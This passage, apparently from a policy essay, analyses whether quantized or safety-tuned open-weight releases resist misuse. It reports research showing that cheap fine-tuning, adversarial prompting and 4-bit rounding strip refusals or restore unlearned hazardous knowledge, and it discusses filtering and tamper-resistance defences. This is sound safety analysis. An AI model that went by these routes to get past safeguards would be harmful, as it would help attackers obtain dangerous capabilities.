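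Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, shows that a company may think it gives up little by publishing at 4 bits. According to the model's download page, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company used quantization-aware training for the expert blocks, the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that take turns processing tokens. Moonshot reported every benchmark score at 4-bit precision, including 84.5 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions on which GPT-5 scored 85.7. It also directed anyone who wanted 8-bit or 16-bit weights to a conversion tool.

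Unpacking the model was harder in practice. In *Python script to decompress tensors?*, a user complained that llama.cpp could not make its own compressed versions until somebody had converted the file to the usual 16-bit format. Programmers can close this gap in the software without recovering the information lost in rounding.

Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, Kimi K3, in much the same way. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a page for a converted copy, lists the original's weights as 4-bit and the numbers passed between its layers as 8-bit. On Hugging Face, one user objected that it made no sense to publish the 4-bit version and keep the 16-bit one "locked away". Others replied that no 16-bit version existed, because Moonshot had trained the model at 4 bits.

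That reply is probably too simple. According to a passage from Moonshot's technical report quoted in another discussion, *BF16 when?*, quantization-aware training began with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. Pretraining came earlier, so Moonshot may well have more precise weights from that stage. But those weights would belong to an unfinished model, and nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether they would be more useful to an attacker.

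DeepSeek published two versions of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to DeepSeek, the finished model uses 4 bits for the expert blocks and 8 bits for most of the rest, while the base model uses mainly 8 bits. Someone who finds the finished model's 4-bit weights awkward to retrain can therefore start from the base model, which is more precise and has had no safety tuning. The base model scores 90.1 per cent on MMLU in DeepSeek's own tests.

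Other groups quickly converted both of these models to new formats. NVIDIA (2026) released a version of Kimi K3 in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, on 14 August, and a version of an updated V4-Pro on 27 August (NVIDIA, 2026). A community article, *INT4 vs FP4*, warns that moving a model from one 4-bit format to another loses information, because the two formats allow different values. The loss can be very small. On five tests run by NVIDIA, its conversion of V4-Pro scored between 0.6 points lower and 2.4 points higher than an 8-bit reference.

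A model can survive much harsher treatment. *Kimi K2.5 REAP50 INT4 W4A16* reports that another Kimi model kept 98 per cent of its average score after half its experts were deleted and the 4-bit weights of the rest were left unchanged. So further compression is not the barrier that the premise requires, at least for models of this size. There do not appear to be published measurements of how well K2 Thinking, K3 or V4-Pro fine-tune from their 4-bit weights, so gpt-oss remains the best evidence on that question.

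These companies published at 4 bits to make the models cheap to run, not to hinder misuse, and they trained the models so that rounding would do as little damage as possible. A developer that wanted rounding to act as a safeguard would have to skip that training, and would then release a worse model than its competitors.

### Who gains from a smaller file

Quantization also makes repurposing cheaper by shrinking the model, which the graphics card has to hold in memory while it trains the adapter. Unsloth's *Tutorial how to fine tune gpt oss* lists the memory needed to train an adapter on each gpt-oss model, starting from 4-bit or 16-bit weights.

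| Model | 4-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | 44 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 210 GB |

These are a vendor's figures for its own software, but their ratio of about three to one is expected when the weights take up most of the memory.

Two attackers might want to retrain a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, one with a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card and the other with a cluster of servers. If the developer publishes no weights, neither can start. If it publishes only the 4-bit copy, the first attacker can train an adapter on the card with 10 gigabytes of memory to spare. The second can do the same, or convert the weights to higher precision and train all of them.

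Suppose the developer publishes the 16-bit weights instead. They are too large for the first attacker's card, but volunteers routinely upload quantized copies of popular models within days, so the first attacker ends up with much the same file. The developer's own 4-bit copy may be better than the volunteers' copy if the developer used quantization-aware training and the volunteers only rounded the weights.

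Only the attacker with the cluster gains from the 16-bit release, which keeps the detail that rounding would have removed. In tests by Kurtić and colleagues, losing that detail lowered the original model's average score by at most about 4 per cent, and further training might recover part of the loss. Withholding the full-precision weights therefore hinders the stronger attacker very little, and the weaker one even less.

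The comparison changes with the size of the model. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up at least 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it does not fit on a 24-gigabyte card. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a card of that size in under 12 hours, and they estimated that a phone could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens while charging overnight.

Most individuals still lack the hardware to run the largest open models. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses K3's experts to 2.5 bits per weight but still needs a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. K2 Thinking is somewhat easier to run. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a developer who ran it at about 15 tokens a second on two Mac Studio desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. Training it would take more memory than running it.

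Cheap fine-tuning also helps students, small companies and safety researchers, as Dettmers and colleagues argued in the QLoRA paper. They acknowledged that people could abuse it, but expected wider access to allow more independent study of the models. These benefits may justify publishing a quantized copy, but they don't show that the copy is safer, since everyone who downloads it gets the same memory savings.

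### Compressing the change instead of the model

One study, *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), does report that quantization protects a model against harmful fine-tuning. It considers a company that fine-tunes a model for its customers and keeps the weights on its own servers. A malicious customer sends harmful training examples. The company trains the model on them, but compresses the resulting change to each weight before deploying the model.

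The compression keeps only the direction of each change and gives all the changes in a block the same size:

new weight = original weight + *γ* × sign(change),

where *γ* is a single number for the block. If training altered three weights by +0.004, −0.001 and +0.002, the average size is about 0.0023, and the compressed changes are +0.0023, −0.0023 and +0.0023. The software then adjusts *γ* to bring the model's outputs closer to those of the uncompressed version. The original weights stay at full precision throughout.

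Compressing the change reversed almost all of the attack's effect on Llama-2-7b. A judge model rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The average was 1.10 before the attack, 3.34 after it and 1.13 once the company had compressed the change. The protection was much weaker for Mistral-7b, whose score fell only from 4.68 to 4.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because Mistral's safeguards depended on a fixed prompt. Compression also reduced accuracy for harmless customers. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama-2-7b answered 63.9 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly without compression and 57.6 per cent with it.

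This method doesn't restrict people who have the weights, because the company applies the compression after the customer's training, and someone who trains a downloaded model can skip that step. The method is a reason to offer fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights private, which is a different policy from publishing a quantized checkpoint.

Another test in the study is much closer to the proposal, and its result counts against the proposal. When Liu and colleagues quantized the whole attacked model in the ordinary way, Llama-2-7b's harm score was 3.34 with GPTQ and 3.35 at 8 bits, practically the same as without rounding. The other three models behaved similarly. Harmful training can therefore survive later quantization almost intact, although NVIDIA's plain rounding removed more than half of what gpt-oss had gained on one of its tasks. The difference may come from the rounding methods,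 the models or the training, and neither study isolates the cause. An attacker who loses too much in the conversion can also try another quantization method.

### What would vindicate the premise

A fair test would need a model that exists at both precisions and an ability that the developer had tried to remove or suppress, or a harmless stand-in for one. Two equally skilled teams would get the same training data and the same budget *B*. One would start from the full-precision weights and the other from the quantized copy, and both could use adapters, unpack the weights or simulate rounding during training. With *S*_B as the highest score that a team can reach within the budget, the premise predicts that

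*S*_B(original) − *S*_B(quantized copy)

is well above the measurement error and stays there as *B* grows.

Suppose the original reaches 60 points with $1,000 of retraining. If the quantized copy reaches only 30 points for the same amount and 35 for $100,000, the premise is right for that model. If it reaches 58 for $1,000, the rounding has achieved almost nothing. The teams should also repeat the exercise with ordinary research tasks, because a copy that is equally hard to retrain for every task would contradict the proposal's second premise.

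The nearest existing result is QLoRA's comparison on MMLU, where the 4-bit models scored a tenth of a point higher. A dangerous skill that depends on long chains of exact steps might degrade more than general knowledge does, as school mathematics did in Kurt's 3-bit copies. The question is more open below 4 bits. Dettmers and colleagues did not fine-tune any 3-bit models, though they suspected that training would recover most of what such rounding removed. At 2 bits, the smaller models have lost so much capability that both attackers and researchers would probably choose a different model.

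## How much fine-tuning undoes safety tuning

Unlike the quantized checkpoint, the red-teamed one can keep the original's full precision. The developer protects it by training it to refuse harmful requests. The fourth premise requires those refusals to survive further training by people who want to remove them. Researchers have tested this since 2023, and in most of their experiments further training removed the refusals quickly and cheaply.

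### What safety tuning changes in a checkpoint

Red-teaming changes a model's weights only if the developer then trains the model to refuse the prompts that worked. If testers found 1,000 such prompts, the trained model may refuse 990 of them and many similar ones. But the training only adjusts weights that already encoded everything the model had learned.

Safety tuning usually uses far less data than pretraining. A million training replies of 500 tokens each would total 500 million tokens, one four-thousandth of the 2 trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers have found it hard to remove afterwards. A model can learn to refuse a question about a poison and still retain the knowledge of chemistry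 needed to answer it.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-tuned models with their base models. The models differed mostly in the first few tokens of a reply, which the researchers called shallow safety alignment. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small safety-tuned model, began 96 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

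The researchers then made base models, which had no safety tuning, begin their replies with the opening words of a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. With some other refusal openings, rates were as high as 16 per cent. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it.

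Safety tuning can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin. Since a model chooses each token in light of the earlier ones, the chance of a harmful reply is roughly

*P*(harmful reply) = *P*(compliant opening) × *P*(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Suppose a base model begins its reply by agreeing to 90 per cent of harmful requests and goes on to produce harmful content in 80 per cent of those cases, so its harmful-reply rate is 72 per cent. Safety tuning cuts the share of replies that begin by agreeing to 1 per cent, but 78 per cent of those replies still go on to be harmful. The harmful-reply rate falls to about 0.8 per cent, and the model does very well on the developer's tests. If someone's later fine-tuning makes the model begin by agreeing 90 per cent of the time again, the rate rises back to about 70 per cent.

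To measure this in real models, Qi, Panda and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

*D* = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*).

For each possible next token, *p* is the safety-tuned model's probability and *q* is the base model's. The sum is zero if the two models agree. If the opening and the continuation in the example each count as a single choice between two options, *D* is about 2.2 for the opening and 0.001 for the continuation. For the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence on harmful replies was likewise large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

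The way developers train models can explain this. People who write example replies almost never start to help with something harmful and then stop, so the training data contains few examples of changing course. Later in training, a reward model scores the model's own replies. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, hardly any harmful continuations are left to penalise.

Fine-tuning reverses safety tuning in the same place safety tuning changed the model, the first few tokens of a reply. After very brief fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-reply rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the probabilities of those tokens changed the most.

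Later work suggests that refusals need not be so shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal calculations distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer, even while the model continues to write the harmful text. The signal is strong at the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn and weak in the reply itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. This made the models more resistant when someone supplied a harmful opening. It does not imply that they would resist retraining, because an attacker who can change the weights can also change the model's behavior after the 20th token.

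### The 2023 experiments

GPT-3.5, the proposal's reference point, was among the first models to lose its refusals through fine-tuning. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers without giving them the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) spent less than $0.20 on this service to produce a version that complied with almost any harmful request. Their training data did not trigger OpenAI's checks, and they told the company about the results before publishing.

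The researchers tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only replies rated 5 counted as harmful. They also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, as a customer with no bad intentions might.

| Model | Training data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
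|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmless (Alpaca) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmless (Dolly) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmful | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmless (Alpaca) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmless (Dolly) | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each test gave the model different background instructions. With more harmful data, the Llama model's rate reached 80 per cent.

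Fine-tuning on harmless data damaged safety less, but the damage was unintended. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the new training may partly overwrite the safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful may make it refuse less. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, possibly because the original safety data covered those areas less well.

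Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 per cent to about 20 per cent, still well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning can require customers to include such examples, but one that has published its weights can only recommend it. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo also stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could find it and shut it down.

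A second experiment is closer to the proposal because it used a large model with published weights. Meta had extensively red-teamed and safety-tuned Llama 2-Chat, and the 70-billion-parameter version was the most capable open-weight chat model at the time. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all of its refusals with one graphics card and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95 per cent), and the retuned model refused 5 (0.6 per cent). A person read all of the retuned model's replies to check the count.

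The retuned model was just as capable on general tests, with its score rising from 62 to 63 per cent on MMLU and from 82 to 83 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. It also largely stopped refusing requests to breach copyright, which the retraining had not covered. Lermen and colleagues worked from an 8-bit copy of the weights, so red-teaming and quantization together did not protect the model. They chose not to release the retuned model or their data.

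### The cost of removal and the cost of training

The $200 bill is tiny compared with the cost of training Llama 2 70B, which took Meta about 1.72 million GPU hours. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, estimated that an outsider would have paid $3 million to $6 million to rent that much computing.

Removing safety tuning soon became much cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports undoing the safety tuning of Llama 3 70B for less than $2.50 and that of Llama 3 8B for less than 50 cents. It also reports that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

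Those figures don't include the cost of training Llama 3 70B, but the compute formula gives a rough estimate. If Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as it did the 8-billion-parameter version, training took about 7.5 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the same price per operation, training would cost $22 million to $45 million.

| Model | Computing to train it | Cost of removing refusals | Ratio |
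|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | $3–6 million | under $200 | at least 15,000 to 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | roughly $22–45 million | under $2.50 | at least 9 million to 1 |

Both columns leave out the cost of people's time. This matters more for removal, because the right expertise can cost far more than $2.50. The training figures also omit failed runs and data collection. But even with $10,000 of an expert's time, removing the refusals would have cost less than 0.05% of what the training cost.

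Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to pay for fine-tuning, because one person can do it and share the result as an adapter for others to download. For Llama 3, the adapter took up less than 100 megabytes. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Whether newer safety tuning lasts longer

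The Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 results are old, and developers have since had reason to make refusals more durable. The broadest recent test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. It searched for the most damaging version of each attack on each model.

An automatic grader scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 21 models still reached harmfulness scores above 0.74. Among ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before the attacks, so it had relatively little safety tuning to lose.

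A model's release date made no clear difference. Qwen3-8B, released a year after Llama 3 8B, reached 0.89, compared with 0.88 for the safety-tuned Llama. There was a small sign of progress within the Qwen3 family, where the finished version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and its worst scores were 0.85 and 0.89. An attacker might need a few more attempts with the finished model but could still succeed. In the Llama 3 family, the finished models scored worse than their base models, mainly because they wrote better answers once they complied.

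Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88. Hossain and colleagues did not test any of the trillion-parameter models that Chinese companies now publish, so their evidence for the largest open models is indirect. But OpenAI and Thinking Machines each successfully retrained their own newer models to comply.

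Safeguards can also fail without fine-tuning. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but complied with nearly all of them under adversarial prompting.

Ordinary safety tuning has become at best slightly harder to remove. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, developers can only hope to make this difficult, which is the aim of the specially hardened checkpoints researchers are now studying.

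### Willingness to answer and ability to help

A model that never refuses may still be useless to someone planning a serious crime, because it may get most questions about building a weapon wrong. Refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, while ability depends on whether its answers are correct and complete enough to use. Either can change without the other, and a model that refuses every question about weapons may still know the answers.

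Hossain and colleagues saw the first case when they removed the requirement to preserve general performance. Qwen3-8B became highly compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. The compliance rate alone would have made this badly damaged model look dangerous.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the two quantities separately and multiplied them:

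effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity measured accuracy. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to harmful uses. The model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, so refusals could not lower its score. A separate set of openly harmful requests measured compliance. The "safety gap" is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when someone removes the safeguards.

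Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 30 per cent and a large one 70 per cent, and that both comply with 5 per cent of harmful requests as released and 95 per cent after retraining. If each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, retraining raises the small model's score by 27 points, from 1.5 to 28.5 per cent, and the large model's by 63 points, from 3.5 to 66.5 per cent. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that the gap widened with size in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. This is bad for the proposal, because safety tuning hides the most capability for harm in the models that a capability threshold is meant to catch.

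The product is only a rough guide to danger. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent, so nearly all of the small model's 28.5 could be luck. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

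The pandemic influenza hackathon mentioned earlier shows how easily people confuse a model's willingness to help with its ability to help. Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. Participants played bioterrorists and had one to three hours to find out how to get the 1918 influenza virus. They could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2 70B side by side, one with Meta's safety tuning and one that others had retrained to remove it.

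The organisers wanted participants to state their malicious purpose openly, so that a model with good safeguards would have clear reason to refuse. Eleven of the 17 did so consistently. Meta's version almost always refused them, while the retrained version nearly always tried to help. The organisers then compared the conversations with a private list of the information a person would need.

No participant found all the information needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. Several learned that obtaining it would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. All but one thought the retrained model was much more helpful than the other model, but it also wasted a lot of their time by making up references and facts. When the organisers asked about the missing items, the model could supply them. However, the organisers already knew the answers and could recognise its mistakes,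 which a beginner could not do.

These results are good evidence about whether a model will comply with requests. The two versions came from the same pretrained model, and Gopal and colleagues say that Meta's version had the same capabilities but revealed them only after laborious prompting. They had also trained the compliant version on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve its accuracy, so removing the refusals had exposed knowledge the model already had.

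The results say much less about how far the model helped. The obvious objection, again, is that no comparison group worked without the models. What matters is the difference

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

If 15 of 50 people with an unrestricted model complete a plan, and 5 of 50 with only a search engine do, the model has raised the completion rate by 20 percentage points. If 14 of the search-only group complete one, the increase is 2 points, which could easily be chance. Everyone in the hackathon had both models and the web, so there was no search-only group for comparison.

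Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They claimed that the model made scattered material easier to find and understand, not that it provided information unavailable elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy. They pointed out that people routinely use language models for information they could have looked up, because the models simplify it for non-experts. This is plausible, but the exercise had no comparison group to measure how much effort the model saved. The participants also produced plans rather than viruses, so the exercise did not test the laboratory work, which may be the harder part.

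The organisers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards. Later experiments support their claim about safeguards. Their claim about ability was a forecast based on a model that often produced fabricated information, and each new model has to be tested separately. In the gpt-oss study, by contrast, OpenAI removed nearly all of the model's refusals and still found it worse than experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols.

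### Why a developer might still ship safety tuning

Developers still have good reason to safety-tune the models they publish. Most people who download a model don't want to misuse it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove its safeguards. A company that puts an open model into a customer-service chatbot will want it to avoid abuse and dangerous advice from the first day. Safety tuning prevents accidents for these users even if an attacker could remove it.

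Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety protections by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues describe a business that fine-tunes a safe model into a tutor for high-school students and assumes that it's still safe. In their tests, training on harmless data was enough to weaken a model's refusals. Such a business should repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, just as it should after quantizing the model.

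Safety tuning also discourages casual misuse. Someone who asks for a threatening letter in a moment of anger may give up after a refusal. In the hackathon, an early refusal by Meta's version often led it to reject later questions too, even when those did not sound malicious. Refusals deter people who are impulsive, unskilled or only mildly interested, but very few of those who will spend ten minutes looking for an unrestricted version, and none who can retrain the model themselves. An open-weight model's refusals provide almost no protection against a well-funded group that wants a biological weapon.

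Red-teaming also documents what the model can do. If testers find that it writes convincing phishing messages in Portuguese, banks can prepare for them and companies that host the model can add filters. These defences could help even against skilled attackers, because they don't depend on the model's refusals or other safeguards.

For the findings to be useful in this way, developers have to publish them and include versions without refusals in their tests. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found little evidence that developers were doing either. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba published low compliance rates for its Qwen2.5 models, apparently without trying to remove their safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

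Publishing a red-teamed checkpoint can also weaken the safeguards of a model that stays private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose owners can watch for suspicious activity. A developer that followed the proposal might sell access to its best model through an API and publish a closely related one. Attackers could then search on their own computers, unobserved, for prompts that get past the published model's safeguards, and try only the successful ones on the API.

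## Checkpoints built to resist retraining

Because people can strip ordinary refusals from a published model for a few dollars, researchers have looked for protections that are harder to undo. The developer of a hardened checkpoint tries to remove a dangerous ability itself, or to make the model resist training that would restore it. Developers can do this by selecting the pretraining text or by changing the weights of the finished model.

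### Durability as a cost

A model that lacks some piece of knowledge can learn it, given enough text and computing. Durability is therefore a cost: the data, computing and skill that someone needs to restore a removed ability. In the notation used earlier, *S*_B(*m*) is the highest score that any version of model *m* can reach for a budget *B*. Against an attacker who needs a score of *s*, the model's durability is

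*D*_s(*m*) = the smallest *B* for which *S*_B(*m*) ≥ *s*.

Suppose hardening cuts a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 70 per cent to 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. If $5 of retraining brings the score back to 65 per cent, the hardening will stop almost nobody, whereas a cost of $50,000 would stop hobbyists but not a government laboratory. Calling the model "tamper-resistant" in both cases would leave out that retraining costs 10,000 times as much in the second.

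Resistance to retraining is less useful when attackers can get a comparable model another way. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) excludes attackers who would use a large fraction of the original training compute, because they could train an unprotected model of their own. If another free model already scores 65, most attackers would find it easier to download that one.

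Researchers often report durability in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. This measure is convenient but can mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get.

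### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested the most thorough approach, which is never to show the model the hazardous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, under a computing contract worth $476,000. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents on topics such as engineering dangerous viruses.

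The filter started with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a larger language model had extracted from scientific papers on the hazardous topics. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strictest filter discarded the rest. A less strict version passed them to a classifier, a small model trained to sort documents, and kept those classified as harmless. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. In a test, the word list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

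To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

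| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus the classifier in the last phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

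Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. On the stricter test of hazardous knowledge, the filtered models scored at the level of guessing, but on the multiple-choice test they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from clues in the answer options.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on 24,453 biology papers. This took two passes through the papers, about 300 million tokens in total, and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted retraining throughout, whereas defences added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text also left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

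The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes filtering as over ten times more effective against such attacks than later defences. The institute helped run the study, so this is not independent confirmation.

The attack was cheap in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not a large amount. The data was more expensive, since the full WMDP collection, which also covers other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on comparable material, but nobody knows how well an attack would work with a cheaper collection. A different method of attack might also succeed sooner,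 so 10,000 steps is not a guaranteed minimum.

Filtering is weak against someone who supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could understand and use facts they hadn't learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this attack, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

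O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about experts, but it is weaker for beginners, who may not understand the document without the model's help.

The experiment also leaves open whether filtering works for strong models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so filtering had less to remove than it would in a leading model. A stronger model might infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and think success may depend on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish.

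In a further experiment, the researchers added false biology documents to the training data, hoping to implant wrong beliefs. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The false documents may have made the models better at recognising how biology questions work.

For the proposal, the main drawback of filtering is that it must happen before training. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to pay for a second pretraining run to produce a filtered version. Training one filtered model for every purpose would be cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted API customers access to a database of the missing material, since the model can use facts supplied in the prompt. The company could then publish the same weights without the database.

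### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then adjusts the weights to minimise

*L*_forget + *α* × *L*_retain.

The first term is large when the model retains knowledge from the forget set, the second is large when it has lost ordinary knowledge, and *α* sets the balance between them. In gradient ascent, a common method, the developer reverses normal training on the forget set, so that each step makes the correct next word less likely. This takes far less compute than a new pretraining run and works on an existing checkpoint, so it suits the proposal better than filtering.

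Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight such methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They rated each by how much hazardous biology it removed and how much general ability it cost:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous score − fall in general ability) / (original hazardous score − guessing).

A score of 1 means that the model can only guess on hazardous biology questions but has lost no other ability. The researchers then attacked the best version from each method. The table shows the results for four methods, including ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), RMU (Random Misdirection for Unlearning), and TAR, which was designed specifically to resist retraining.

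| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | After the most effective tampering | Conversation (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 steps restored more than 30 percentage points of hazardous knowledge in every model that was still useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. Circuit breaking and ELM looked almost perfect before the attacks.

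One training step on a few dozen examples cannot teach a model a large body of biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach. Safety tuning also suppresses knowledge without removing it, though a safety-tuned model refuses to answer, while an unlearned model answers wrongly. A developer that tested only with prompts could easily mistake suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge. For example, the circuit-breaking model scored 28 per cent under the best prompt-based attack, just two points above its normal result.

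### Why 4-bit rounding can restore forgotten text

An attacker may not have to train the model to recover what it unlearned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, made them unlearn that text, and then rounded their weights. When the unlearning method tried to preserve other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding.

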